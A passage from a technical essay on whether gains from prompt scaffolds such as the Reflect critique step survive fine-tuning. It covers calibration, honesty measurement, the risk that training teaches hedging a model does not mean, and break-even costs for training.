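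Pres and colleagues treat calibration as consistency between what a model does and how it describes itself. This suggests a better use for the votes. A developer could train the model to state a confidence of 0.6 when 60% of its samples agree, without changing its answers. The user would then get an estimate of agreement from a single reply. Like the agreement rate itself, this estimate would be too high when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

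### Honesty and calibration after removal

None of these experiments measures how much of a scaffold's gain in honesty or calibration remains after the scaffold is removed. The retention figures are for conformity to principles, accuracy and task success. Li and colleagues measured honesty without an honesty prompt, but the behaviour came from specially written exchanges, so there was no scaffold score to compare it with. The same is true of Anthropic's honesty fine-tuning, which beat most prompts without using any prompted answers as training data.

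Reflect's 98% is a poor substitute for a direct measure of calibration. Only one of the twelve principles concerns confidence, and the judge checks only whether an answer states a degree of confidence, not whether that degree is right. Calibration could therefore get much worse with little change in the average across principles.

Training a model on its revised answers can teach it to express doubt that it doesn't have. This would happen if the museum's chatbot was in fact sure of 1650 and was trained on its hedged revision. Suppose the critique step adds a hedge to 40 answers in 100, mostly the weaker ones, and the trained model learns to hedge that often but not which answers to hedge. It may score just as well on the principle about uncertainty, but users can no longer use its hedges to decide which answers to check.

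A direct test would use the same four conditions but measure honesty and calibration. For honesty, the researchers could use the pressure test of Ren and colleagues. They would have to repeat its neutral questions after training, because training can change the model's belief as well as its willingness to state it. For calibration, they would record the model's stated confidence and report both calibration error and AUROC.

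### When training pays for itself

A developer who is satisfied that the gain survives can compare the cost of training with the savings. If training costs $F$ and removing the scaffold saves $s$ per query, training pays for itself after $F/s$ queries. At \$500 for training and \$0.002 saved per query, that is

$$\frac{500}{0.002} = 250{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

The \$500 has to cover producing the training data, the training run and testing the result. The data may be the cheapest of these. At Reflect's measured average of 3,717 tokens per prompt, 2,000 prompts would take about 7.4 million tokens. A service that already runs Reflect has those answers on file.

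A service with 10,000 queries a day would recover the \$500 training cost in 25 days, and one with 1,000 a day would need 250. The smaller service would lose money if it rewrote its constitution every six months, because each \$500 round of training would save only about \$365 before the next. Changing the constitution in a prompt costs almost nothing.
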